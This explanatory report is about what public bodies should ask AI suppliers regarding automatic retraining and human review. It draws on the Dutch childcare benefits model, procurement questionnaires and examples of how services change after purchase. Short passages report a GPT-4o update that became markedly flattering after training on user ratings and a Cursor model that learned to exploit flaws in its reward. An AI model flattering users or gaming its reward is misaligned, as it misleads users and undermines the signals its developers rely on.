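# What public buyers should ask about automatic retraining and human review in AI services

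## Two separate design choices behind one question

Public bodies pay suppliers to run artificial intelligence (AI) services that score applications, answer enquiries, sort correspondence and forecast demand. English councils typically buy such technology rather than build it, according to *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide that the Local Government Association wrote with two regulators and London's technology office. Before awarding a contract, a buyer can use a questionnaire to ask bidders whether the live system will retrain itself on the data that passes through it and whether people will check what it produces.

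Automatic retraining changes the system over time, while human review happens before each output reaches anybody. A service can have both, only one, or neither, so asking whether it has a retraining loop or a "human in the loop" wrongly treats them as alternatives.

### What a model is and when it changes

An AI service is built around a model, which is a formula that turns information about a case into an output, such as a score or a paragraph of text. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few dozen in a small model to billions in a large one. During training, software goes through past examples for which the right answer is on record and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to those answers. Using the trained model on a new case does not change the parameters.

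In this invented example, a council buys a service that scores benefit claims to select which ones to check. The council receives 2,000 claims a month, and 100 of them contain an error that changes the amount due. The service gives every claim a score between 0 and 1. Four benefits officers check the 200 claims with the highest scores, 50 each, and find errors in 60 of them. The other 1,800 claims go straight to payment, including 40 with errors that nobody sees.

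Suppose only three of the model's parameters matter for one of these claims: a starting value of −3, a weight of 1.2 because the rent changed recently, and a weight of 0.8 because the claimant is self-employed. Their sum, z, is −1.0, which the model converts into a score of 0.27 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). If the 200th-highest score that month is 0.40, the claim goes to payment unchecked.

Six months later the same claimant sends in an identical claim. A frozen model, one whose parameters stay the same until the supplier releases a new version, scores it 0.27 again. But suppose the supplier has since retrained the model on the officers' findings, and claims with a recent rent change often contained errors. The weight for a changed rent rises from 1.2 to 2.0, which raises the sum to −0.2 and the score to 0.45. The cut-off is still 0.40, so the claim now goes to an officer, although neither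 the claimant's circumstances nor the benefit rules have changed.

That is retraining, which means changing a model's parameters by training it on further data. The officers' findings are one kind of feedback data, which also includes the ratings, corrections and outcomes a service records while in use. A service has an automatic retraining loop if it retrains the model on data from live use and the new version goes live without a person approving it. Some systems retrain after each new record or small batch, which engineers call online learning.

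Official language can blur the difference between training and use. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) defines machine learning as the development of systems that "improve their performance on a given task over time through experience". A buyer could easily read this as a promise that the product will improve in use, but a frozen model learns only before its release. A frozen model is not automatically the safe choice, either. The Local Government Association warns that a system that works well at first may stop working well as circumstances change, and it suggests that contracts provide for checks such as regular retraining, or for a way out.

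### Where people come in

Case review means that a person checks an individual output before it takes effect and can override it. This is what "human in the loop" usually means, but the phrase can also describe a service in which people check only some outputs. The imaginary council's officers review 200 of 2,000 outputs a month. A low score is also an output, and claims with low scores go to payment without anyone checking the score.

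People can also take part in retraining. Somebody has to supply the right answers, and when an officer records "error" or "no error" against a claim, that record can serve as a label for the next round of training. Somebody may also have to decide whether a new version goes live, a step known as release approval. A supplier whose staff label data could therefore answer "yes, there is a human in the loop" in good faith, even though nobody reviews decisions before they reach residents. A service with diligent case review may still change its parameters overnight without anyone's approval.

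The Local Government Association separates the two matters in its proposed questions for bidders. It asks how often the technology trains and where the data comes from. Under a different heading, it asks whether council officers can challenge the system's decisions, and at what points.

| | No case review | Case review |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | A chatbot on a council website that answers residents directly and changes only when the supplier releases a new version | A Dutch rent benefit pilot of 2021, in which fixed indicators picked out claims and an official assessed each one |
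| **Retrains automatically** | Traffic lights whose control model retrains every night on road-sensor counts and sets the timings itself | The Dutch risk model for childcare benefit, as Amnesty International described it |

The chatbot and the traffic lights are hypothetical examples, while both Dutch systems were real. A lack of case review isn't necessarily a fault. Nobody could approve every change of a traffic light, and the Local Government Association notes that traffic management bears less on a council's equality duties than a tool for identifying vulnerable residents or possible criminals. Public bodies tend to feel reassured by systems in the right-hand column, but the Dutch case is a reason to examine them more closely.

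### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of parents' registered childcare costs in advance and settles the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family that received too much has to repay the difference. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to decide which claims its staff should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes this model as a black box with a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked without programmers specifying the changes. Amnesty found that the officials who handled the selected files had no access to the information behind the risk scores.

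Official documents confirm most of this and qualify one part. The fullest account is a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021), which describes how the model ran from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before payments went out, the model scored draft decisions on rent and childcare benefit from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The highest-scoring claims went to officials, and the number sent depended on how many staff were free. The officials did not know a claim's score or why it had been selected. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked the claimant for documents if something looked wrong.

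The number of claims they handled is less clear. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to manual checking, but also that the benefits office in principle checked every claim scoring above 0.8. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) puts the number of people whose claims officials examined after selection at about 79,000 between 2014 and 2019, or over 1,000 a month for the two benefits together.

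According to the same letter, staff, never the model, decided who was entitled to what. By that account, this was case review of every flagged claim.

Human review was also part of the retraining. Staff built the first version from claims that officials had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the claims that officials assessed after the model had selected them then became further training examples, alongside some that the office had picked at random. Each refresh changed the weights of the indicators and dropped those that no longer helped to predict errors. An official's finding therefore settled a family's claim and also helped to determine whom the model would select later. If reviewers tend to go along with whatever a system flags (automation bias), their mistakes can become training examples for the next version.

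Whether the model had an automatic retraining loop in the strict sense is harder to establish. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also calls it self-learning, but the evidence it collected points to updates at intervals. It obtained eight scorecards, the lists of indicators and points that training produced, dated from March 2016 to April 2019 and at least three months apart. The office had not documented any training before March 2016. The finance ministry mentions interim evaluations and says that an indicator was sometimes added or removed, but it does not say in its 2021 letter who approved each new version. "Self-learning" fairly describes where the examples came from, but it leaves open whether anyone had to sign off the result, which a buyer would want to know.

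One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. A "no" raised the risk score, though never enough on its own to get a claim selected. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister. People had put the indicator in, and it stayed for more than five years. It lost weight as retraining gave the model more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019 because it had stopped predicting errors, not because it was wrong to use. In 2022 Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality, since its purpose was to show how long someone had been in the country.

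The scandal extended far beyond the model. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet fell in January 2021. Amnesty International lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless recovery of money among the causes, alongside the algorithm. A missing signature on a childcare contract could lead the authority to take back everything a family had received. Accounts differ on what selection did by itself. Amnesty writes that it immediately led the authority to suspend benefits, whereas Ministerie van Financiën says that new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, while existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested.

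The officials' checks did not protect people, partly because the officials applied the same strict rules to every file, which led to harsh results even with a human deciding. They also could not see the overall pattern of selection. Hiding the score may have kept them from deferring to it, but an official looking at one file could not notice that the model kept selecting the same kind of family. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes some of this to demography, because low earners receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

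When the benefits office tested a successor on 500 rent benefit claims in September 2021, it changed both design choices. Staff chose the indicators from experience, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and did not give them variable weights. They did not reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims, and the new system had no learned parameters to freeze. Officials now knew why they had received a claim, and they told the claimant. The office could have made either change without the other, because whether a model retrains does not determine whether reviewers can see why it selected a claim.

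### Why the question comes before the purchase

The Dutch benefits office developed its own model, but its officials still could not see why a claim had reached them. A public body that buys a service is further removed from the model. The supplier knows how the system works and how it changes, and may have licensed the model from another developer.

The Local Government Association points out that a council in England remains answerable for how its decisions affect equality even when it contracts the work out. Under data protection law, the council is also expected to understand how the technology works. The association therefore wants the council to decide before awarding the contract whether the supplier may train on the council's data, and to write that decision into the contract. A buyer that leaves this until later has to negotiate with a supplier that already has the contract.

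Asking early has limits because, as the UK Government guidelines acknowledge, an AI system's behaviour and its consequences often become evident only in deployment. The imaginary council could not have learned from a questionnaire that its weight for a changed rent would go from 1.2 to 2.0, but it could have found out whether the weight could change at all, who would approve the change, and whether the council would be told. The claimant whose score went from 0.27 to 0.45 will complain to the council, and without those answers its officers cannot even tell her that the model has changed.

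## What procurement questionnaires ask and what suppliers answer

Many American cities and counties use the same form to question AI suppliers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, published it as the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The form has 23 open-ended questions about an AI product. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies use it, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how suppliers fill it in. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* repeats the coalition's question about overrides word for word.

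The GovAI Coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed FactSheets. A supplier that joins the registry pledges to complete one for each AI system it intends to sell to government, and to keep each FactSheet up to date.

### One "yes" for several different systems

Near the end of the form, the coalition asks whether a human can overwrite the system's outputs and whether "overwritten outputs help calibrate the system in the future". It asks nearly the same question earlier, in a row on robustness, right after a question about outliers. The later version covers human review and retraining in one sentence, so a supplier can answer both parts with one word.

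Suppose an officer at the imaginary council opens a claim that the service scored 0.45, finds nothing wrong and marks it correct. At one supplier, software retrains the model that night on the day's overrides, and the new version scores claims from the next morning. At another, an analyst collects three months of overrides, discards any that look like mistakes, retrains the model, tests it on old claims and asks the council's permission before releasing it. At a third, an engineer reads the overrides and rewrites one rule by hand, without retraining the model. All three suppliers can truthfully answer yes, but only the first retrains its model automatically.

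The supplier may also be using "calibrate" in the statistical sense, which means adjusting a model's scores until they match real frequencies. If only one in five of the claims that score 0.45 turns out to contain an error, the supplier can convert 0.45 into 0.20 and adjust all the other scores along the same rising curve. The claims stay in the same order, so the officers still receive the same 200. Retraining the weights can change the order, and therefore which residents the officers investigate.

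The first half of the question is about whether a person can overwrite an output, which is a feature of the software. The council's supplier could truthfully answer yes even if officers rarely press the edit button, the button works only after the payment has gone out, or nobody opens 1,800 of the 2,000 claims. The Dutch benefits office could have answered yes to both halves, and a buyer would still not have known who approved each version, or that officials could not see why the model had picked a claim.

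A "no" to the second half isn't much safer. A supplier that doesn't retrain on overrides may still retrain on other feedback data, such as which claims later led to repayments, or on data from its other customers.

### Questions about how the model changes

The coalition has two more rows relevant to retraining. In the first it asks, "How often is data added to the training set?" A supplier that adds last month's claims to its files on the first of every month could truthfully answer "monthly" even if it trains on them once a year or never. In the second row the coalition asks how often the supplier updates the models "for users", which is more relevant because it concerns the version in service. But a buyer can't tell from the answer "every three months" whether anyone approves the new version, and a supplier that uses online learning may not count its daily adjustments as updates.

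This row is useful to a buyer that wants a frozen model because it covers whether the user can choose "staying on the current model". A supplier can offer that choice in good faith and still withdraw the old version after six months.

The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* splits the subject into separate questions. It is the second of three documents that a state agency completes for an AI system it buys. Agency staff, led by the system's owner, tick boxes to record whether the supplier gives notice of updates, whether the state must approve them, whether the supplier deploys them automatically and whether the state can opt out. If the supplier has specified none of this, the agency must clarify it before signing. Staff also record how the supplier tests an update for changes in performance, bias and security, whether a rollback is available, and whether the agency has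 a chance to test the update before it goes live, which Virginia requires for high-risk systems.

The boxes are more informative than the coalition's open question because staff can tick several at once. This distinguishes a supplier that deploys updates automatically but gives notice and lets the state decline from one that simply deploys them. But there is no box for where an update comes from. An automatically deployed version could be one that the supplier's engineers spent months building, or one that software trained overnight on the agency's own cases.

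Virginia also asks staff to record whether the supplier will use state data to train or improve its models. They may not proceed with the purchase if the supplier will do so without clear limits, but training with the state's explicit permission and controls is acceptable.

British buyers' questions are more favourable to retraining. *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers* lists questions that public bodies can add to an invitation to tender under RM6200, a UK government purchasing scheme for AI. It calls "mechanisms to feed back into the data model" crucial to ethical use and advises buyers to tell bidders that such considerations count. A supplier with an automatic retraining loop could therefore present it as what the buyer wants, while one that keeps its model fixed between carefully tested releases might feel obliged to justify doing so.

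The same list has a heading on concept drift, under which suppliers explain how they will keep the service from drifting from its "intended purpose or outcome". Engineers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that the right answer for a given kind of case has changed, for instance because the benefit rules have changed. A model that isn't updated can lose accuracy in this way even if its purpose stays the same. A later question, on how the supplier will sustain accuracy over time, is closer to the engineers' meaning, but a supplier can answer it by describing retraining without saying who checks the result.

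The Local Government Association recommends that English councils settle in the contract how often the supplier retrains. It also suggests asking bidders whether the newly trained technology will be available only to the council or will go into the product sold to other organisations. If several councils share a model, officers in one town change the scores of claimants in another. A council that forbids training on its own data may still receive a model that has been changed by training on other buyers' data.

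The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit organisation that works on public procurement, offers a broader wording. Its *Key questions to ask* include "Will the AI system retain or learn from our data inputs?", followed by the terms and controls that would apply. Retaining inputs is different from learning from them. A chatbot can store a resident's earlier messages and use them in later replies without changing its parameters, and a supplier can store this year's inputs and train on them next year. The organisation also asks buyers to consider whether they will have a say in how the supplier retrains the model on their data, and how they will track versions of prompts and settings, since changes to these can alter a service's behaviour without retraining.

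These questions are for the buyer's own staff, and mainly for purchases where a supplier builds or adapts a system. For ready-made products, the Open Contracting Partnership expects procurement officers to focus on matters such as licensing and access management. It seems wrong to ask less about these products, because the buyer usually has little influence over how they change.

### Questions about who checks the outputs

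Under RM6200, suppliers are asked to describe "the level of human decision-making at critical control points". The supplier decides which points are critical. For the imaginary council's service, it could choose the officer's check of a flagged claim, the engineer's sign-off of a new version, or a manager's monthly look at the statistics. A supplier that has release approval but no case review can therefore answer fully and honestly by describing only release approval.

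The Local Government Association asks more searching questions, but mostly of the council. It says council staff assessing data protection risks should consider whether human review is meaningful and documented, and whether reviewers have adequate training and the authority to override outputs. It warns that if staff do not systematically monitor, evaluate and at times challenge the outputs, the council may be making "solely automated" decisions, which carry higher data protection risks when they significantly affect people. It suggests asking bidders how much training officers will need before they can challenge an output, and whether staff will learn about their tendency to accept outputs without scrutiny.

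This division makes sense because the reviewers usually work for the buyer. A supplier that writes "officers review every output" is therefore making a promise about the buyer's staff. It knows whether its software shows officers a reason for each score and lets them change the score, but it cannot know whether four benefits officers with 50 claims each will have time to read the reasons.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* has buyers ask themselves whether they need a human to validate the results or whether an automated output is acceptable. The Open Contracting Partnership also has buyers decide which policies will govern human-in-the-loop oversight of critical decisions, and its *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* includes human-in-the-loop design among the criteria for judging bids. A panel that awards marks for this must first define the phrase, or it may reward a supplier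 for employing people to label training data.

Virginia's supplier assessment covers updates thoroughly but has no box for whether agency staff review or override outputs. The closest boxes cover how residents can challenge a decision and whether the supplier supports appeals. Oversight is covered in an earlier impact assessment, which the agency completes before it buys. Virginia does forbid agencies to use a system for decisions or approvals if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. But an agency could still complete the supplier assessment without finding out whether the software lets a caseworker change a score.

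| Wording | Design choice it reaches | What a supplier can truthfully leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition: "How often is data added to the training set?" | Retraining, indirectly | When the model trains on the added data, and who approves the result |
| GovAI Coalition: choice of "staying on the current model" | Retraining: whether the buyer can keep a frozen model | How long the old version stays available, and whether it learns between releases |
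| GovAI Coalition: whether "overwritten outputs help calibrate the system in the future" | Retraining, joined to a question on human review | Whether software or a person turns overrides into a new version, and how often officers override anything |
| Commonwealth of Virginia: "Vendor deploys updates automatically" | Release approval by the buyer | Whether the supplier's own staff approve updates, and whether updates come from live data |
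| *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*: "mechanisms to feed back into the data model" | Retraining, as something desirable | Any check on the feedback before the model learns from it |
| *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*: "human decision-making at critical control points" | Case review or release approval, as the supplier chooses | Every point that the supplier does not regard as critical |
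| Local Government Association: "How often is the AI-based technology trained" | Retraining | Whether the new version goes live without approval |
| Local Government Association: whether officers can "challenge the decision-making", and at what points | Case review | Whether officers have the time and information to do so |
| Open Contracting Partnership: "retain or learn from our data inputs" | Retraining and data storage together | Later training on stored inputs, if the supplier answers only for the present |
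| Open Contracting Partnership: policies for "human-in-the-loop oversight" | Case review, in most readings | Nothing, since the buyer writes the policy |

None of the wordings in the table requires a supplier to state explicitly both that data from live use retrains the model and that the new version goes live without a person approving it. Virginia's wording comes closest, if staff read the boxes on state data, approval and automatic deployment together.

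### What suppliers wrote on 39 forms

A careful supplier could volunteer information that the questions leave out. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that suppliers submitted to the coalition by October 2025 to see what they disclose in practice. They also interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in total. Nine worked for suppliers, in roles from marketing lead to chief executive, and ten worked in public bodies, five of them in city IT departments.

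Two of the researchers scored the forms independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. The rubric gives one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for a substantive answer. They applied it to four subjects: what the system is for and where it should not be used, how the supplier governs its AI work, what data the system trained on, and how the supplier tested it.

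Suppliers did best on purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the full three points. On training data, only seven forms earned three points, while ten earned two and 22 earned one. One low-scoring supplier wrote that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods", and another wrote that customers' own staff trained the model. The second answer matters for questions about retraining because it could mean either that a caseworker's daily corrections change the model or that a customer uploads a set of examples once, at installation.

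The researchers quote one answer that earned full marks, from a company selling a writing assistant. The company trains its model on a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts, with details that identify people removed. A government buyer can learn from this that the model trains on live use, and which users' text it includes. As quoted, the answer does not cover how often the company retrains the model or who approves the result, so even a top mark for training data can leave a buyer without those details.

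Suppliers' answers about performance were worse. On 21 of the 39 forms, suppliers gave no results, though 18 of those forms mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure without describing the test behind it, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and some reported time savings instead of performance. No supplier earned the top mark of three points, which required describing the method and results, naming who did the testing, and explaining when and how the supplier updates and re-tests the system. This is the closest the scoring comes to covering updates, but because the top mark also had other requirements, the scores don't measure how many suppliers described their updates properly.

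Kuehnert and colleagues publish no separate scores for the coalition's questions on updates and overrides. They read and coded the answers to all 23 questions, but report only the themes relevant to the form's purpose. In one answer they quote, a supplier wrote that updates occurred "frequently", which could mean nightly retraining or a new release every few months. The researchers group this answer with other assurances that create a favourable impression.

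The other supplier wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through a "mandatory human review process". The buyer can't tell from this who must review what. The reviewers could be the supplier's staff checking a sample of outputs before each release, or the buyer's caseworkers checking every output before it takes effect. The quoted answer also omits the number of outputs per reviewer and the share that reviewers change. Reviewing cases one at a time is also a doubtful remedy for bias, as the Dutch case showed.

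Two quotations cannot show how common such answers are. The suppliers in the sample also chose to take part in a disclosure scheme, so suppliers elsewhere may well have different incentives and may disclose less. The researchers acknowledge that they had to use judgement in deciding what counts as a partial or a substantive answer.

### Why suppliers hold back

Some of the reasons are commercial. Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they regarded their prompts, fine-tuning and internal rules of thumb as the core of their business, and one called its methods "our edge". They also assumed that anything they wrote to a government would become public under freedom of information law. One supplier feared its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Smaller firms worried most because they had no large legal department to tell them what they could safely disclose.

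Councils in England can expect the same hesitation. According to the Local Government Association, a bidder may ask officers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it explains how its technology works. A council can agree to treat information as confidential, but it must still comply with the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemptions for commercial interests and for information given in confidence may apply. The association advises councils to explain this to bidders at the start.

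Other suppliers did not have the information. Many build their product on another company's large model and have no access to its training data or inner workings. Some used the FactSheet to mark where their responsibility ended, and several suggested standard answers for the most common underlying models, since "everyone is using GPT". This dependence affects the coalition's question about staying on the current model more than any other question. A supplier that rents its model can promise not to change its own software, but it can keep the underlying model unchanged only while the other company keeps that version running.

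Suppliers also had little to gain from detail. Because the coalition makes completed forms searchable, some treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Not every buyer objected; one city finance specialist reported caring only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. Others wanted to know whether a system would keep training on city data and how it might change over time. The coalition presumably included its questions on updates and overrides to find this out. Its own reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

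### The form as a first conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works as a way to start a dialogue but is not a sufficient basis for an assessment. Buyers and suppliers both described it as a way to build trust. The researchers accuse no supplier of bad faith, and they consider a vague answer useful if it leads the buyer to ask a better question. Their example is the answer "mandatory human review", which a buyer can follow up by asking what the reviews involve. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone, and they recommend that local governments use independent audits, pilots and tests for technical evaluation instead of relying on the forms.

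They also attribute the thin answers to pressures on suppliers rather than to the template. This explanation is persuasive for training data, because a full answer could reveal a method or require knowledge that the supplier lacks. It is less persuasive for the two design choices. A supplier can write in one sentence whether a person approves each new version of its own software, and a competitor would gain very little from that answer. If suppliers leave it out, a likely reason is that the coalition never asked for it. The study has no scores for those questions, so it cannot show whether this is the reason, but a buyer can rewrite a question far more easily than it can change a supplier's incentives.

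It is unclear whether mandatory disclosure would improve suppliers' answers. San Francisco's local law, implemented through the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, requires departments and suppliers to answer 22 standard questions about AI tools already in use, and each department must submit an inventory every year. Annual answers are useful because a model may change after purchase. By contrast, the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* announced that state agencies no longer needed the department's statewide factsheet on generative AI, although the department added sections on safeguards and types of data to its risk assessment. Kuehnert and colleagues leave the comparison between mandatory and voluntary disclosure to future research, but warn policymakers that mandatory disclosure may have similar weaknesses.

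Suppliers can give answers in conversation that they would not give on a public form. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a supplier that filled in the form frankly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. Conversations can also help buyers rule suppliers out. In an illustrative case from the Local Government Association, a council that wants a chatbot interviews four suppliers. It rejects two because they cannot answer questions about the council's equality duty or the diversity of their training data, and a third because it cannot confirm that residents' data will stay within UK jurisdiction.

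## How an AI service can change after purchase

After purchase, an AI service may stop behaving as it did in the demonstration a council saw. Retraining can cause this, and so can changes that leave the model's parameters untouched. For each kind of change, a buyer needs to know what data it uses, what triggers it, how soon it affects residents, who could stop it and what the logs would contain afterwards.

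### Learning after every record

The basic rule of online learning, which software applies as soon as the right answer for a record arrives, fits on one line:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error on the latest record

The error is a number that measures how far the model's output was from the right answer. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast that error would grow if the parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Engineers choose the step size, usually a small number, to limit how much a single record can change the model.

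Suppose an officer opens the imaginary council's claim that scored 0.27 because the claimant rang with a question, and finds that the amount due is wrong, so the right answer was 1. With the usual error measure for this kind of model, the gradient for the starting value and for both weights is the score minus the right answer, or −0.73. With a step size of 0.1, all three parameters rise by 0.073, and the weight for a changed rent goes from 1.2 to about 1.27. An identical claim now scores 0.31. After two more such findings it scores 0.41, which is above the cut-off of 0.40, so the next such claim goes to an officer.

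The change takes effect with the next claim, and no person decides on individual updates. People, normally the supplier's engineers, can only switch the learning off or set limits on it beforehand. The council's 200 findings a month could produce 200 versions of the model. Nobody can later show why the claim once scored 0.27 unless the supplier saves the parameters at each update, or keeps the starting version and the records in order to replay them in sequence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that such a system has no natural boundary between one version and the next, and suggests keeping detailed logs of what it learned.

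### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, retrains its Tab model on live use. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which software gives each action a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase its rewards.

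In Jain's simple example of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

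The update resembles the one-line rule, except that it moves the parameters towards more reward instead of away from error. The calculation works only on suggestions that the current version produced, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In 2025, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Because release is a step in the training, a buyer that insisted on a month of tests before every release would in effect be asking for a different training method.

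The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. That is a benefit, but the figures come from the company, and an accepted suggestion isn't necessarily good code.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and deploys it if the results are good. In a live comparison between versions, the gains were modest: the share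 of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor twice had to repair the reward after the model learned to exploit flaws in it.

Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each version or software deploys it once the tests pass. So even with this fairly open account, it is unclear whether Composer has an automatic retraining loop in the strict sense.

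### Retraining on a schedule

Most retraining is slower. The imaginary council's supplier might retrain the model once a quarter, on 600 of the officers' findings at a time. Retraining starts on a set date or when an alarm goes off because accuracy has fallen. Residents notice no change until the supplier releases the retrained model, which could be the same night or weeks later.

This route gives people the best chance to intervene, because they can test a finished version and then refuse it. It can also leave the clearest record, with a version number, a release date, a copy of the training data and the test results. But neither the review nor the record is guaranteed. Even quarterly retraining can be fully automatic, with software releasing each new version without anyone checking it.

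A supplier can truthfully call a model "frozen" if it stays unchanged between releases, even if the supplier retrains it on live data four times a year.

Some companies want to retrain models in response to events rather than on a schedule. Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for training specialised models, complains in a press release that retraining is "episodic and calendar-driven". It says its product turns repeated failures, user overrides and shifts in the incoming cases into training examples, then checks each update against current traffic before rollout. A press release isn't evidence that many suppliers work this way. But if a supplier does, a buyer could trigger retraining without knowing it because its officers overrode the system unusually often that month.

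### Ratings and corrections

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. For a chatbot, the examples often come from users. A thumbs-down marks an answer as poor. If an officer rewrites a letter that the system drafted, the supplier can train the model to prefer the officer's version to the original.

The supplier normally decides when it has enough data to retrain a model and when to release the result, which then reaches every user within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The model became markedly more flattering, and OpenAI, which alone could withdraw the update, began doing so on 28 April,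 according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these releases, noted that ChatGPT's GPT‑4o had already gone through five major updates, so a log that records only "GPT‑4o" would not show which version was in use.

Corrections are also hard to learn from because a single remark can call for both general and limited changes. Suppose an officer tells a drafting tool, "The deadline is wrong, and keep it short, this lady has poor eyesight." The correction to the deadline should apply to every future letter, but the request for a shorter letter should apply only to people with poor eyesight. If the tool doesn't separate the two, it could shorten everyone's letters. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a research paper on learning from chat logs, proposes splitting each remark into parts to prevent this. Some parts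 become default behaviour, some apply only under certain conditions, and some do not reinforce anything.

A supplier can change a service's outputs without changing the model's original parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes low-rank adaptation, a popular technique that adds small trainable layers on top of a frozen base model. The supplier trains only the added layers, so it can truthfully say that the base model is frozen even though last month's corrections have changed the service's outputs.

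### A moved threshold

The council's cut-off of 0.40 depends on how many claims its four officers can check. If two of them leave, the software sends 100 claims and the cut-off rises. If the council doubles the team instead, it falls. Assume the same 2,000 claims each time and a model that nobody has touched:

| Officers | Claims checked | Cut-off | Errors found | Errors missed | Claim scoring 0.27 | Claim scoring 0.45 |
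|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.55 | 42 | 58 | Paid unchecked | Paid unchecked |
| 4 | 200 | 0.40 | 60 | 40 | Paid unchecked | Checked |
| 8 | 400 | 0.25 | 78 | 22 | Checked | Checked |

In the last row, the council scrutinizes the claimant with the score of 0.27 because it hired staff. Selection at the Dutch benefits office also depended on staffing.

Software can also move the cut-off to meet a target. If the supplier requires at least 40% of checks to find an error, 60 errors in 200 checks is too few, so the software will raise the cut-off until the rate is high enough, say 42 errors in 100 checks. Like retraining, this uses the officers' findings, but it changes only the cut-off, which is outside the model. The new cut-off applies from the next claim or the next monthly batch.

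Someone with access to the settings, who may well work at the council, can usually change the cut-off. The cut-off is a single number, so recording it takes almost no storage. If the log holds only the score, an officer who sees 0.45 in March and 0.45 in June won't be able to tell why one claimant got a letter and the other didn't.

GitHub's Copilot, another code assistant, provides a real example of a threshold. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot used a small scoring model, of the same mathematical type as the council's, to decide whether to show a suggestion. The model had 11 inputs, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. GitHub could have changed what every user saw by editing that threshold, without training anything. One input was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so that choice could affect the next output even though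 no parameters had changed.

### Memory and documents

In many chatbots, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Stored memory works in much the same way, but uses notes from earlier conversations instead of documents.

An ordinary website update can change an AI service's answers. For example, when a council's web team replaces its page on rent changes, the chatbot may give the new deadline to the next resident who asks.

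*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much memory alone can improve an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. The underlying model, Mistral Large, did not change during the experiment. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks from simulated bank customers four times and could search about 700 policy documents. In the memory condition, it stored a short when–then rule after each attempt. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the model without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the model without memory had never solved.

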